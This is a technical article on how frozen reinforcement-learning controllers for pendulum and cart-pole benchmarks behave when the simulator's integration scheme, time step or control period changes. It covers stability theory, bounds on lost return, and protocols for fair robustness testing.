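Suppose the cart is at the target but moving at speed $v$. The controller applies an acceleration of $-2v/h$, which changes the velocity from $v$ to $-v$ over one period. Explicit Euler moves the cart with the old velocity, so the cart ends the period at position $hv$, moving back toward the target. After another period it is at the target again, with speed $(1-h)v$. The speed keeps falling by the factor $1-h$ every two periods, so the cart comes to rest.

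A real cart slows smoothly, stops a distance $hv/4$ from the target, and returns to the target at velocity $-v$. The next period repeats this on the other side, so the cart oscillates forever, and shortening the period only makes it oscillate more often. Under semi-implicit Euler, the new velocity carries the cart to position $-hv$, and after the second period its speed is $(1+h)v$, so the motion grows.

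At $h = 0.05$, with an initial speed of 1 and a reward of $-(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$ per step, 200 steps give:

| Simulator | Speed after 10 seconds | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler (native) | 0.006 | −21 |
| Exact motion | 1 | −200 |
| Semi-implicit Euler | about 146 | about −420,000 |

This controller violates the one-step consistency condition. The exact and Euler positions differ after one step by $h^2|u|/2$, which equals $h|x_1 + 2x_2|/2$ for this controller. Consistency requires this difference divided by $h$ to shrink to zero with $h$, but it stays at $|x_1 + 2x_2|/2$. Euler is consistent for any bounded acceleration, but this controller's accelerations grow like $1/h$. In Nešić and Teel's later list, the broken condition would be the one on bounded actions. The Lyapunov condition still holds, because under Euler two periods multiply the whole state by $1-h$ at every step size.

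A gentler controller, $u = -x_1/4 - x_2$, scores between −46 and −51 in all three simulators. Its native return is less than half as good as that of the controller that fails. If the reward also subtracts $0.001u^2$ for effort, as Gymnasium's pendulum does, the two native returns are about equal. With either reward, native return does not predict which controller will fail in another simulator.

A controller can fail on the exact model even if its actions are bounded and the model it was built on is consistent. For the system $x' = x + u$, Nešić and Teel give a controller that shrinks the state by a factor of $1 - h^2/2$ per step on a slightly inaccurate model. The decay rate is about $h/2$ per second, which approaches zero as $h$ shrinks, so no single $\alpha_3$ works for every $h$. On the exact model the state grows by about $h^3/6$ per step, because the model's error is larger than the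 controller's stability margin.

### Optimal controllers can fail too

*Optimization based stabilization of sampled-data nonlinear systems via their approximate discrete-time models* (Grüne and Nešić, 2002) is the classical work closest to reinforcement learning, because its controllers also come from optimisation. One of its examples has three variables in a chain. Each variable is the rate of change of the one before, and the controller sets the rate of change of the last. The cost is the squared distance from the target after three periods. The optimal controller for the Euler model brings this cost to exactly zero on that model, but on the exact model it multiplies one component of the state by about −2.644 every period, regardless of the period's length.

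This cost does not penalise large actions, so the optimiser can choose actions that grow like $1/h^3$. Grüne and Nešić obtain a positive result when the cost per step increases with both the distance from the target and the size of the action. They hold the control period fixed and refine only the integration steps inside it. Under further conditions on the machine, the lowest achievable total cost then serves as the Lyapunov function, and the optimal controller transfers to the exact model in the practical sense.

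Guarantees that a controller built on one approximation works on another need much stronger assumptions if the control period shrinks together with the integration step. In that case, an effort penalty no longer guarantees bounded actions. For example, for $x' = u^3$ with cost $x^2 + u^2$, the optimal action is $-(x/h)^{1/3}$, which goes to infinity as $h$ goes to zero. The pendulum and cart-pole benchmarks take one integration step per action, so they are in this harder case.

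### A bound on the lost return

Stability theory concerns where the state ends up. To compare returns instead, let $G$ be the native simulator and $F$ the test simulator, both running the same frozen controller from the same start for $N$ steps. Let $V_n(s)$ be the total reward the controller collects in $n$ steps of $G$ from state $s$. This is the value function of reinforcement learning, not a Lyapunov function. Let $s_0, s_1, \dots$ be the states in the test run.

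At $s_k$ the native simulator would have moved to $G(s_k)$, but the test simulator moves to $F(s_k)$. Replacing one simulator by the other a step at a time gives an exact identity, because all the intermediate terms cancel:

$$J_F - J_G = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \bigl[V_{N-k-1}(F(s_k)) - V_{N-k-1}(G(s_k))\bigr].$$

Let $\Delta$ be the largest one-step gap, and suppose that moving the state by a distance $d$ never changes the value by more than $Ld$. Then

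$$|J_F - J_G| \le N L \Delta.$$

*Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2018) proves the discounted version, in which $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $N$ and the average gap over visited states replaces the largest gap. The paper studies simulators learned from data, but the algebra does not depend on the source of the error.

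Now let the episode cover a fixed time $\tau$, so that $N = \tau/h$, and use the time-normalised return, with each reward weighted by $h$. If the one-step gap is at most $Ch^2$, the bound becomes

$$|J_F - J_G| \le \frac{\tau}{h} \cdot L \cdot Ch^2 = \tau L C\,h.$$

Halving the step therefore halves the bound, provided that $L$ stays the same.

### Why the constant can make the bound useless

At $h = 0.05$, the pendulum's largest one-step gap between E and SI is 0.0525 radians, so the bound on the difference in unweighted return over 200 steps is $10.5L$. The reward's limits alone keep any two returns within about 3,260 of each other, so the bound is informative only if $L$ is below about 310 per radian. A displacement of one degree could then change the remaining return by at most 5.4 points. But a fraction of a degree can decide whether the rod reaches the top or narrowly fails and has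 to swing again, which loses far more than that.

One can try to calculate $L$ from the dynamics. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows, for both deterministic and random transitions, that if one step stretches distances by at most a factor $K$, the two simulators differ by at most $\Delta(1 + K + \dots + K^{n-1})$ after $n$ steps. Near upright, an uncontrolled pendulum stretches small displacements by about 1.2 per step at $h = 0.05$, so the sum over 200 steps is about $3 \times 10^{16}$. Shortening the step does not help much, because the growth depends on the elapsed time.

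Discounting can tame the sum, but only if it outpaces the growth. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, bound the lost return under the condition

$$\gamma L_f(1 + L_\pi) < 1,$$

where $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ measure how steeply the dynamics and the controller respond to a change in their inputs. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L_f$ at least 1.2, the pendulum violates the condition even if the controller ignores the state altogether. Where the condition does hold, the bound can still be very loose. Timor and colleagues tested 525 combinations of system, controller and model error. The bound held in every case, but at the median it was 29 times too large on one group of problems and 286 times too large on the other.

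The older simulation lemma does worse here because it compares two simulators by how differently they distribute probability over next states. By that measure, two deterministic simulators whose next states differ only in the last decimal place are completely different. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the formula in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) gives a bound of 9,900 on a difference in total discounted reward that cannot exceed 100.

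Controllers are often meant to remove sensitivity, but these estimates treat them as adding it. A good balancing controller pulls nearby trajectories together, so the true $L$ can be modest even though the uncontrolled rod is unstable. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this for trained networks using the maximal Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$, the average rate at which nearby trajectories separate. On the DeepMind Control Suite's cart-pole balancing and swing-up tasks, controllers trained with SAC and TD3 had negative exponents, so small differences died out. Controllers trained with Dreamer V3 had positive exponents for the state on these tasks, although differences in reward still died out.

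On the walker and cheetah tasks, all three algorithms gave positive exponents for both state and reward, even though their average scores were good. In one example, a change of 0.0005 degrees in a walker's torso angle led to clearly different motion after 50 steps and a substantially different total reward.

*Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) finds that this becomes serious for discounted returns when trajectories separate faster than the discount shrinks later rewards, or $\lambda > -\ln\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the threshold is growth of about 1% per step. That paper considers small changes to a network's weights, but *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) restates the result for changes of state. Above the threshold, a displacement $d$ can change the value by an amount proportional to $d^\alpha$, where $\alpha = -\ln\gamma/\lambda$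 is below 1, so no finite $L$ is guaranteed.

A rough calculation extends this to integration error. Two simulated trajectories initially differ by order $h$, and by the time the difference has grown to full size, discounting has multiplied the remaining rewards by a factor of order $h^\alpha$. The return gap is then of order $h^\alpha$ instead of $h$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, halving the step would reduce the gap by only about 7%.

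### What a trained network satisfies

Training at one fixed step does not enforce any of the theorem's conditions, but some of them hold in the benchmark anyway. Both test problems limit the motor, so the actions are bounded whatever the network has learned. If the cart in the counterexample could accelerate at no more than 2, its speed could change by at most 0.1 in one period of 0.05 seconds. The endless reversal on the exact model could then persist only at speeds up to 0.05, as a small jitter around the target.

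The usual schemes are also consistent when actions are bounded and forces are smooth, but contact can make them inconsistent. In a one-dimensional example by Nešić and Teel, the speed jumps from 1 to 10 as the state crosses zero. An Euler step that starts at $-h/2$ ends at $h/2$, while the exact motion ends at $5h$, so the gap is proportional to $h$ and consistency fails. A rigid foot striking the ground causes a similar problem.

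That leaves the Lyapunov function, where a frozen network differs from the families in the theorem because its weights do not change with $h$. *On the stability of nonlinear sampled-data systems and their continuous-time limits* (2022) later proved that, under mild smoothness conditions, a controller stabilises the exact sampled system at all sufficiently short control periods if and only if its limit stabilises the machine in continuous time. For a frozen network, that limit is the network itself. The periods may vary from one action to the next, and the state converges to the target rather than only coming near it. However, the result requires convergence near the target to be exponential and the controller to output exactly the action that holds the machine there. A trained network's output will usually be slightly off, so the machine will settle a little to one side of the target.

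Freezing the counterexample's gains at their values for $h = 0.05$ gives the controller $u = -20x_1 - 40x_2$, which stabilises a cart in continuous time. With a step and control period of 0.025, it works under E, SI and the exact motion. At 0.05, it works only under E. A frozen controller can therefore tolerate a shorter step and still fail when only the scheme changes.

Could the network's own value function serve as the Lyapunov function, as in Grüne and Nešić's theorem? The pendulum's penalty has the right form near upright, since it grows with angle, speed and torque. The cart-pole's reward, $\cos\theta$, does not, because a cart that drifts along the track with its pole upright receives full marks. Discounting adds another obstacle. If $c(s)$ is the cost of the current step and $W(s) = c(s) + \gamma W(s')$ is the discounted cost still to come, then

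$$W(s') - W(s) = (1-\gamma)W(s') - c(s).$$

So $W$ falls only when the current cost exceeds a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the future cost. When a pendulum passes the top too fast, its current cost is low but its future cost is high, so $W$ rises. The theorem also assumes an exactly optimal controller, which training does not produce.

After training, one could still look for a Lyapunov function $V$ at the single step the benchmark uses. It would have to fall by more at each step of the native simulator than the change of scheme could add back:

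$$V(s) - V(G(s)) > M\,|F(s) - G(s)|$$

at every state outside a small region around the target, with $M$ the steepness of $V$. For E and SI the right-hand side is $M h^2$ times the acceleration, which is easy to compute. The hard part is finding $V$ and checking the inequality over the whole region, including states that the test episodes never visited.

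## What else changes with the time step, and how to test fairly

The pendulum's code, like most of the theorems above, uses a single number for both the integration step and the control period. Reducing it from 0.05 to 0.025 seconds roughly halves the numerical error, but it also halves the duration of each action and doubles the number of rewards in ten simulated seconds from 200 to 400. Retraining the controller with the same discount factor would also discount future rewards twice as fast in simulated time.

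The last effect concerns retraining only, because a frozen controller's weights no longer depend on a discount factor.

### Rewards and discount factors

Simple scalings remove the effects on rewards and discounting. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, start from a return defined in continuous time,

$$R = \int_0^\infty \gamma^t\, r(s(t), a(t))\, dt,$$

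where $\gamma$ is the discount per second. With one action per step of length $h$, the matching sum is

$$R_h = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (\gamma^h)^k\, r(s_k, a_k)\, h.$$

So the code should multiply each reward by $h$ and use $\gamma^h$ as the discount factor per step. As a rule of thumb, a discount factor $g$ per step gives a horizon of about $1/(1-g)$ steps, beyond which rewards count for little. If $g$ stays fixed while $h$ decreases, the horizon in seconds shrinks in proportion to $h$.

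Suppose a pendulum controller swings the rod up in two seconds, with an average reward of −6 per step, and then balances it at a reward of 0. At $h = 0.05$, a discount factor of 0.99 per step is $0.99^{20} = 0.818$ per second.

| Quantity | $h = 0.05$ | $h = 0.025$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards over 10 seconds | −240 | −480 |
| Sum of rewards times $h$ | −12 | −12 |
| Horizon with 0.99 per step | 5 s | 2.5 s |
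| Weight of a reward 5 s ahead, with 0.99 per step | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Discount per step that keeps 0.818 per second | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| Horizon with that discount | 5 s | 5 s |

Dividing the time-normalised return by the native step turns −12 back into −240, which is easier to compare with published scores.

Averaging the reward over the number of steps is not a safe substitute. If the code still ends the episode after 200 steps, the run at $h = 0.025$ lasts five seconds, and the average reward per step falls from −1.2 to −2.4 although the swing-up is identical. The time limit therefore has to stay fixed in seconds.

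Time weighting also leaves a small error, because a sum of rewards sampled at the start of each step only approximates the integral. For a rod that starts at the bottom and ends upright, the sum is too low by about $h/2$ times 9.87, which is 0.25 at $h = 0.05$ and 0.12 at $h = 0.025$. On the scale of the original benchmark, the same motion would score about 2.5 points differently at these two steps. Evaluating the reward at the same moments in every run, for example every 0.05 seconds, removes this difference.

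### A held action is a delayed action

A controller computes its action from the state at the start of the control period $T$ and holds it until the end. The state information is $T$ seconds old by then, and $T/2$ old on average. Holding the action therefore has nearly the same effect as delaying continuous feedback by $T/2$. For a command that varies as a slow sine wave, the main component of the resulting staircase lags by exactly $T/2$.

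Delay reduces damping. The lightly damped balancing controller described earlier gave the rod a net spring strength of 40 and a damping of 1.5. Gravity pushes the rod away from the top with an acceleration of $15\theta$, so the controller has to supply $-55\theta - 1.5\theta'$. If its information is $T/2$ old, the controller acts on roughly $\theta - (T/2)\theta'$ instead of $\theta$, and the damping drops to about $1.5 - 55T/2$, which is 0.125 at $T = 0.05$. Continuous feedback would shrink an oscillation to 47% of its size each second, but the oscillation shrinks only to 94% when the action is held for 0.05 seconds and the motion is computed exactly.

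With one integration step per action, the same controller shrank oscillations to 46% of their size per second under SI and let them grow by 28% under E. Neither result is accurate for a controller that acts every 0.05 seconds, because the error of SI almost completely cancels the delay from the hold, while the error of E adds to it. A simulator that takes one SI step per action can therefore make a controller look much better damped than it would be on a real pendulum.

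### Fixed controllers at other control periods

An experiment on a robotic lawnmower shows how differently frozen and retrained controllers can respond to a shorter step. Jonnarth, Johansson and Felsberg (2024), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents for Online Coverage Path Planning*, trained networks in simulation to drive the mower over all of an unfamiliar area, choosing a new speed and turning rate every 500 milliseconds. They then ran the networks on a real mower in an indoor arena with simulated obstacles and a simulated distance sensor. The scores are the average times, over six maps, to cover 90% and 99% of the area.

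| Network input | Setting | Control period (ms) | Minutes to 90% | Minutes to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation | Simulation | 500 | 6.0 | 9.1 |
| Current observation | Real mower | 500 | 7.0 | 10.6 |
| Current observation | Real mower | 15 | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| With the last ten actions | Simulation | 500 | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| With the last ten actions | Real mower | 500 | 7.3 | 10.3 |

None of these networks had any training on the real mower. Shortening the control period from 500 to 15 milliseconds cut the time to 99% coverage by more than two minutes, to below the time in simulation. A real mower has no integration scheme, and the score is in minutes, so only the control period, of the four effects, applies here. Jonnarth and colleagues suggest that the faster loop lets the network correct its errors sooner. One network also receives its last ten actions. They kept its control period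 at 500 milliseconds because at another rate those actions would no longer correspond to the same moments in the past, a problem for any controller whose memory is measured in steps.

Retraining gave the opposite result. The times to 99% coverage below, again in minutes, are from simulation, with a separate network trained for each entry.

| Step in training and test (ms) | Current observation | With the last ten actions |
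|---|---|---|
| 150 | 12.7 | 13.7 |
| 250 | 9.3 | 10.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.5 |
| 1,000 | 9.6 | 9.1 |

The networks trained at 150 milliseconds were the slowest, but the training setup put them at a disadvantage. Every network trained for the same number of steps, so those with shorter time steps saw fewer complete episodes. The discount factor stayed at 0.99 per step, which gives a horizon of 50 seconds at 500 milliseconds but 15 seconds at 150. At its top speed of 0.26 metres per second, the mower can travel 13 metres in 50 seconds and less than 4 metres in 15. Jonnarth and colleagues acknowledge both points and suggest that tuning the discount factor might help.

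The reward may have mattered too. The published formula caps the coverage reward at 1 per step, so mowing the same strip earns over three times as much total reward at 150 milliseconds as at 500, while the collision penalty stays at 10. Multiplying the coverage reward by the length of the time step would remove this imbalance. The collision penalty does not need scaling because it applies once per collision.

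*PhiBE-Q-Learning* (Zhu, 2026) isolates the control period in a simulated cart-pole experiment by using SI with $h = 0.002$ throughout. It compares ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, with a version derived for continuous time. Both learned from the same data, in which each action lasted up to 0.2 seconds. Zhu then ran the frozen controllers from the same 100 starting states near upright, with control periods of 0.2, 0.02 and 0.002 seconds.

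| Control period (s) | Ordinary Q-learning: mean survival (s) | Continuous-time version: mean survival (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.28 | 0.88 |
| 0.02 | 1.27 | 10 |
| 0.002 | 1.29 | 10 |

An episode ended when the pole reached the horizontal or after ten seconds, so the continuous-time version never dropped the pole at the two shorter periods. At a period of 0.2 seconds, a single push changes the pole's angular velocity by about 1.8 radians per second, which is very coarse for balancing. A comparison at that period alone would have favored the wrong controller. Both controllers are weighted sums of fixed features, not neural networks, so the result does not show how common such reversals are among trained networks.

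The evidence for large networks comes from robot arms. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, tested vision-language-action models, which convert camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The models had learned to act 20 times per second. Cui and colleagues ran them at 5 to 100 actions per second, keeping the physics at 500 steps per second and the starting states and time limit in seconds the same. The table gives two models' success rates, each as a percentage of that model's success rate at 20 actions per second.

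| Actions per second | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 74% | 94% |
| 25 | 100% | 98% |
| 50 | 89% | 96% |
| 100 | 71% | 93% |

Cui and colleagues had predicted in advance that a change of rate would do little harm, and they record that they were wrong.

OpenVLA-OFT outputs eight actions at a time and executes them all before it processes new images. It therefore processes new images every 0.4 seconds at 20 actions per second, but only every 1.6 seconds at 5. Forcing it to process new images every 0.4 seconds raised its relative success at the slowest rate from 10% to 80%. Allowing four times as much time for the task instead raised it only to 21%. A fair test of this kind of controller has to report both the time between actions and the time between observations.

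The same experiments show that a time limit set in steps can greatly reduce success when the action rate rises. If the step limit for 20 actions per second is also used at 100 actions per second, an 11-second task ends after 2.2 seconds. At that rate, the fixed limit cut OpenVLA-OFT's relative success from 71% to 3%.

Some controllers are built to run at several rates. *ODE Policy* (2026) describes a network that outputs a direction of motion at each point, which the controller integrates to get a path for the arm. One model trained at 20 actions per second succeeded in 94.8% of trials at that rate, 93.3% at 40 and 92.5% at 80. Finer integration at the original rate moved the path by at most a millimetre but still gave 92.8%, so the faster rates had no clear separate effect. The integration step here belongs to the controller, so the result doesn't show how a change in the simulator would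 affect success.

### A test with two grids

To separate integration error from the control period, one can run the same frozen controller on two grids of settings.

The first grid keeps the control period at its native value and varies the scheme and the integration step. For the pendulum, each action lasts 0.05 seconds, and the simulator covers that time in one, two, four or eight steps of E, SI or RK4. In Gymnasium's Hopper, halving the step means doubling the frame skip from four to eight. If the code computes one reward per action, the number of rewards and the discount horizon stay the same, so the returns need no rescaling.

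The second grid uses a very small integration step throughout and varies only the control period, with time-normalised returns and a time limit in seconds. Its entry at the native control period is also the reference for the first grid. For the pendulum, RK4 with a step of 0.001 seconds would be reasonable. The test is to halve the step and confirm that the returns barely change. This test may fail with rigid contacts, because in some engines a shorter step also changes the contact law.

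The lightly damped balancing controller is simple enough to work through both grids by hand. Each entry below is the factor by which a small oscillation grows or shrinks in one second, so the rod is stable where the entry is below 1. In the first grid, the control period is 0.05 seconds:

| Integration step (s) | E | SI | RK4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.28 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| 0.025 | 1.10 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
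| 0.0125 | 1.01 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

All three schemes approach 0.94 as the step shrinks, E from above and SI from below. In the next table, the fine-integration column gives the results from the second grid. The other two columns give results when the integration step and the control period change together.

| Control period (s) | Fine integration | One SI step per action | One E step per action |
|---|---|---|---|
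| 0.1 | 1.80 | 0.44 | 3.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 1.28 |
| 0.025 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| 0.0125 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

The control period matters a great deal for this controller. At 0.1 seconds the rod is unstable, but this does not show up in the SI column because SI's integration error grows along with the delay and offsets it. Someone who edited the single time step in the pendulum's code and left SI in place would therefore get values between 0.44 and 0.47 and conclude that the step hardly matters. The calculation covers only small oscillations under a linear controller, but a trained network also behaves roughly like a linear controller close to the balance point, unless its torque is at the limit.

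Cyranka and colleagues' comparisons of E with SI at the native step belong in the first grid. Their runs at shorter steps belong in the SI and E columns of the last table.

Established robustness tests do not necessarily cover changes in scheme or time step. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed masses, friction, gravity and wind in five MuJoCo tasks and added noise to observations and actions, but did not vary the scheme or the step. LIBERO-RIG varies eleven properties of the robot and its setup, including the control rate, but not the physics step. Two benchmarks do not represent the whole field, but a good score on either of these is no evidence that a controller tolerates a different integrator.

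### Choosing what to score

Reinforcement learning papers report several kinds of return. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, argue that the right kind depends on what the simulator is for. If it stands in for a machine that will keep learning in use, researchers should count the rewards earned during learning, including the effect of exploration. If the aim is to find the best controller for the simulator itself, they should freeze the network and score it in separate episodes. The paper leaves aside the case where a controller trained in simulation moves to a real machine. A test of robustness to the integrator is closer to that case, but it still scores a finished controller, so separate episodes with exploration switched off are appropriate.

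Many training runs save the network at intervals and keep the version with the best score. That choice should be based only on scores in the native simulator, from starting states not used in the test. Picking the version that scores best in the test simulator would make that simulator part of the training.

The time-normalised return is the natural basic score, although its average over starting states can hide rare failures.

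For detecting a change, the paired difference is more sensitive. For each starting state $s_i$, it is

$$D_i = J_{\text{test}}(s_i) - J_{\text{ref}}(s_i),$$

where $J$ is the time-normalised return. Some starting states are much harder than others, and pairing removes most of that variation. Suppose returns vary across starts with a standard deviation of 80 in both simulators, and the correlation between the two is 0.95. With 100 starts, the standard error of the average difference is about 2.5 with pairing and 11.3 with separate random starts.

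When the mower's time step went from 500 to 15 milliseconds, its time to 99% coverage on the six maps changed by −2.6, −2.9, +0.8, −4.1, −2.3 and −2.8 minutes. The average change is −2.3 minutes, but coverage took longer on one map. A report should include the spread of the $D_i$ as well as their mean, since large gains and losses can cancel.

In chaotic systems, individual runs can differ greatly between integrators even when the change of integrator has no systematic effect. A useful control is to run the reference simulator twice, from starting states that differ by about a rounding error, and measure how far apart the two runs end up.

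Neither score shows whether the result would hold for another network from the same training algorithm. Random initial weights and random exploration can produce controllers with similar native scores but different weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues trained 12 networks with different random seeds for each setting and ran each one in 20 test episodes. That gives 240 returns but only 12 independent networks, so the uncertainty should be based on the 12. Cui and colleagues had the same issue with tasks instead of seeds. Treating 168,000 episodes as independent gave a 95% interval of 0.765 to 0.769 for a success rate. Treating the task as the independent unit gave an interval of 0.742 to 0.789, about twelve times as wide. Even 12 seeds can miss a rare problem. If one network in 20 is fragile, there is a 54% chance that none of the 12 is.

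Zhao and colleagues also compute the area under the curve of test return against disturbance size. The same summary works for integration steps, preferably on a logarithmic scale, because on a linear scale the interval from 0.025 to 0.05 seconds would count as much as all shorter steps together. A single area can still hide a sharp failure at one step, so the full curve should accompany it.

Their results suggest that robustness should not be judged by the training score. Among seven variants of one training algorithm, those with higher training returns usually had lower test scores. The correlation was −0.95 for Half Cheetah with noisy observations, but +0.32 for the double pendulum with altered masses. These correlations are rough because they rest on only seven points, and none of the disturbances was a change of integrator. The cart example illustrates a similar point by construction,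 since the controller that worked only under explicit Euler had the better native return.

The worst return over the tested starts matters most for safety, but sampling estimates it poorly. Adding starts can only make it worse, so studies that use different numbers of starts can't be compared on it. If none of 20 random starts fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. That limit falls to about 3% after 100 starts without a failure and about 0.3% after 1,000. Finding rarer failures requires a deliberate search for bad starting states.

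## Returns under changed schemes and steps: pendulum and cart-pole

Cyranka and colleagues ran each frozen controller for 100 episodes in each of four simulators, which used explicit or semi-implicit Euler at either the native step or half that step. On the pendulum, a deep network performed about equally well in all four when its scores were put on a common time scale. Three formulas with four constants each lost hundreds of points under explicit Euler, although one of them matched the deep network in the native simulator. A network with ten hidden neurons was more robust than the formulas but less robust than the deep network.

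### From a deep network to a formula

Cyranka and colleagues trained the deep networks with a standard implementation of TD3, a widely used algorithm for continuous actions, and kept the version of each network that scored best during training. TD3 stores the states, actions and rewards from training in a replay buffer. The cart-pole network has hidden layers of 400 and 300 units and about 120,000 weights.

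Most of the simpler controllers started as copies of these networks. Cyranka and colleagues drew random states from the replay buffer and fitted a simpler function to the deep network's actions in those states. One was a small network, with 10 hidden neurons for the pendulum and 25 for the cart-pole. The others were formulas they found with PySR, a program that evolves a population of formulas and limits their length. The search used only addition, multiplication, division and scaling. Allowing functions such as tanh gave similar returns with longer formulas.

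A formula fitted in this way controls the pendulum badly. One scored −1,061 on average, compared with about −1,974 for a rod that never leaves the bottom. The fit minimises the average torque error over the sampled states, but this average can be small even when the errors are large at the few moments that determine whether the pendulum swings up.

Cyranka and colleagues therefore tuned the constants to raise the return itself, by two methods. CMA-ES tries a cloud of settings, ranks them by return and moves the cloud towards the better ones. The other method computes the gradient of the return through every step of the simulated episode. Both optimise the formula for the native simulator, and the gradient method differentiates the scheme's own update rule. (The algorithm as printed tunes the small networks too, though the text discusses tuning only for formulas.)

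With $\omega$ for the angular velocity, the two tuned pendulum formulas are

$$u_{\text{gradient}} = -\frac{(1.30\,\omega + 4.18\sin\theta)\cos\theta + 0.36\sin\theta}{0.52},$$

$$u_{\text{CMA}} = -\frac{(10.59\,\omega + 42.47\sin\theta)\cos\theta - 1.2\sin\theta}{5.06}.$$

The two controllers are nearly the same, although they look different. After the division, the coefficients of $\omega\cos\theta$ are 2.50 and 2.09, and those of $\sin\theta\cos\theta$ are 8.04 and 8.39.

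The fifth pendulum controller has a separate origin, in *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (Landajuela, Petersen and colleagues, 2021). Their method trains a recurrent neural network to write formulas symbol by symbol, and the training favours its best formulas over its average ones. For machines with several motors, it converts an existing network into formulas one motor at a time, but the pendulum has only one motor. Across eight benchmarks, the resulting formulas beat seven deep reinforcement learning algorithms on average rank and on average normalised reward. Landajuela and colleagues also argue that short formulas are easier to understand and behave predictably. Their pendulum formula is

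$$u = -7.08\sin\theta - \frac{13.39\sin\theta + 3.12\,\omega}{\cos\theta} + 0.27.$$

The constant 0.27 makes the rod settle about one degree away from upright, which costs almost nothing in reward.

### The pendulum scores

The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the return over 100 episodes. The last column gives the mean absolute difference between E and SI from the same starting state.

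| Controller | SI, 0.05 (native) | E, 0.05 | SI, 0.025 | E, 0.025 | E/SI difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, gradient-tuned | −207 ± 183 | −604 ± 490 | −431 ± 396 | −910 ± 853 | 479 ± 416 |
| Formula, CMA-ES-tuned | −165 ± 113 | −659 ± 461 | −331 ± 225 | −1,020 ± 801 | 538 ± 401 |
| Landajuela formula | −150 ± 87 | −703 ± 445 | −318 ± 190 | −994 ± 777 | 577 ± 401 |
| Small network | −157 ± 99 | −304 ± 308 | −311 ± 196 | −290 ± 169 | 188 ± 285 |
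| Deep network | −149 ± 86 | −138 ± 77 | −298 ± 171 | −278 ± 156 | 18 ± 38 |

When the step shrinks to 0.025, the deep network's return under its own scheme goes from −149 to −298, exactly double, and the standard deviation doubles too. This is what we would see if the network performed as before but twice as many rewards were summed. The much lower returns printed for every controller at 0.025 therefore may not mean that the controllers got worse.

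The paper gives episode lengths only for the native steps, but the cart-pole scores imply that episodes had more steps when the time step was shorter. An episode of the usual 500 steps can earn at most 500, yet the deep network averages 760.9 at half the native step. The limit there must have been at least 761 steps, and a limit of 1,000 would cover the same five seconds as before.

Halving the scores at 0.025 puts everything on the native scale.

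| Controller | SI, 0.05 | SI, 0.025 | E, 0.05 | E, 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, gradient-tuned | −207 | −216 | −604 | −455 |
| Formula, CMA-ES-tuned | −165 | −166 | −659 | −510 |
| Landajuela formula | −150 | −159 | −703 | −497 |
| Small network | −157 | −156 | −304 | −145 |
| Deep network | −149 | −149 | −138 | −139 |

Under SI, no controller's average moves by more than nine points, and nearly all of the loss in the averages comes from the change to E. Cyranka and colleagues write that the Landajuela formula's performance "changes dramatically" when the step is halved under SI, but this is wrong for the mean return. The apparent drop from −150 to −318 is almost entirely due to summing twice as many rewards per episode. Their plots show some trajectories that keep circling at this setting, but with a standard deviation of 95 on the native scale, very few of the 100 scored episodes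 can have gone badly wrong.

The flat SI columns are weaker evidence of robustness than they look, because the control period shrank along with the integration step. SI's integration error may be hiding the effect of the control period, as it did for the lightly damped linear controller.

### Why the formulas fail under explicit Euler

Once the rod is close to the top and moving slowly, any of the three formulas will hold it there in either simulator, so the trouble starts elsewhere. Near upright, each formula reduces to a linear law. For $h = 0.05$, all three shrink small deviations to 16% or less of their size each second under both schemes, and the Landajuela formula shrinks them to about 1% under E.

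The swing-up is more delicate because the rod has to reach the top at roughly the right speed. In all three formulas the velocity term changes sign with $\cos\theta$, so it pushes the rod in its direction of motion below the horizontal and brakes it above. If the rod passes upright at more than about 1.6 radians per second, even full torque cannot stop it before gravity pulls it down the other side. It then swings through the lower half, where the formula adds energy again, and returns to the top.

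Explicit Euler makes an overshoot more likely because it adds artificial energy when the rod is below the horizontal. A formula whose constants suit SI can therefore bring the rod up too fast under E. The study did not isolate this mechanism, but it is a likely one and fits the orbits that Cyranka and colleagues found for the Landajuela formula, in which the rod keeps rotating.

It also fits the spread of the scores. Suppose that each run under E either succeeds, with the same mean and standard deviation as the formula's runs under SI at the same step, or fails and scores some lower value $F$. The mean and standard deviation in the table then determine both $F$ and the share of failures. For the Landajuela formula at $h = 0.05$, 62% of runs fail and $F$ is about −1,050. The study's search for the worst run of this formula under E supports this estimate, since the run it found lost 5,391 points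 in 1,000 steps, an average of 1,078 per 200 steps.

| Formula | Estimated failures, E at 0.05 | Estimated failures, E at 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Landajuela | 62% | 45% |
| CMA-ES-tuned | 55% | 45% |
| Gradient-tuned | 43% | 29% |

These estimates assume only two outcomes and ignore some failures that the gradient-tuned formula probably has natively as well. Still, the average of −703 describes the runs poorly. Some rods went up as usual and the rest never settled, so few runs are likely to have scored near that average.

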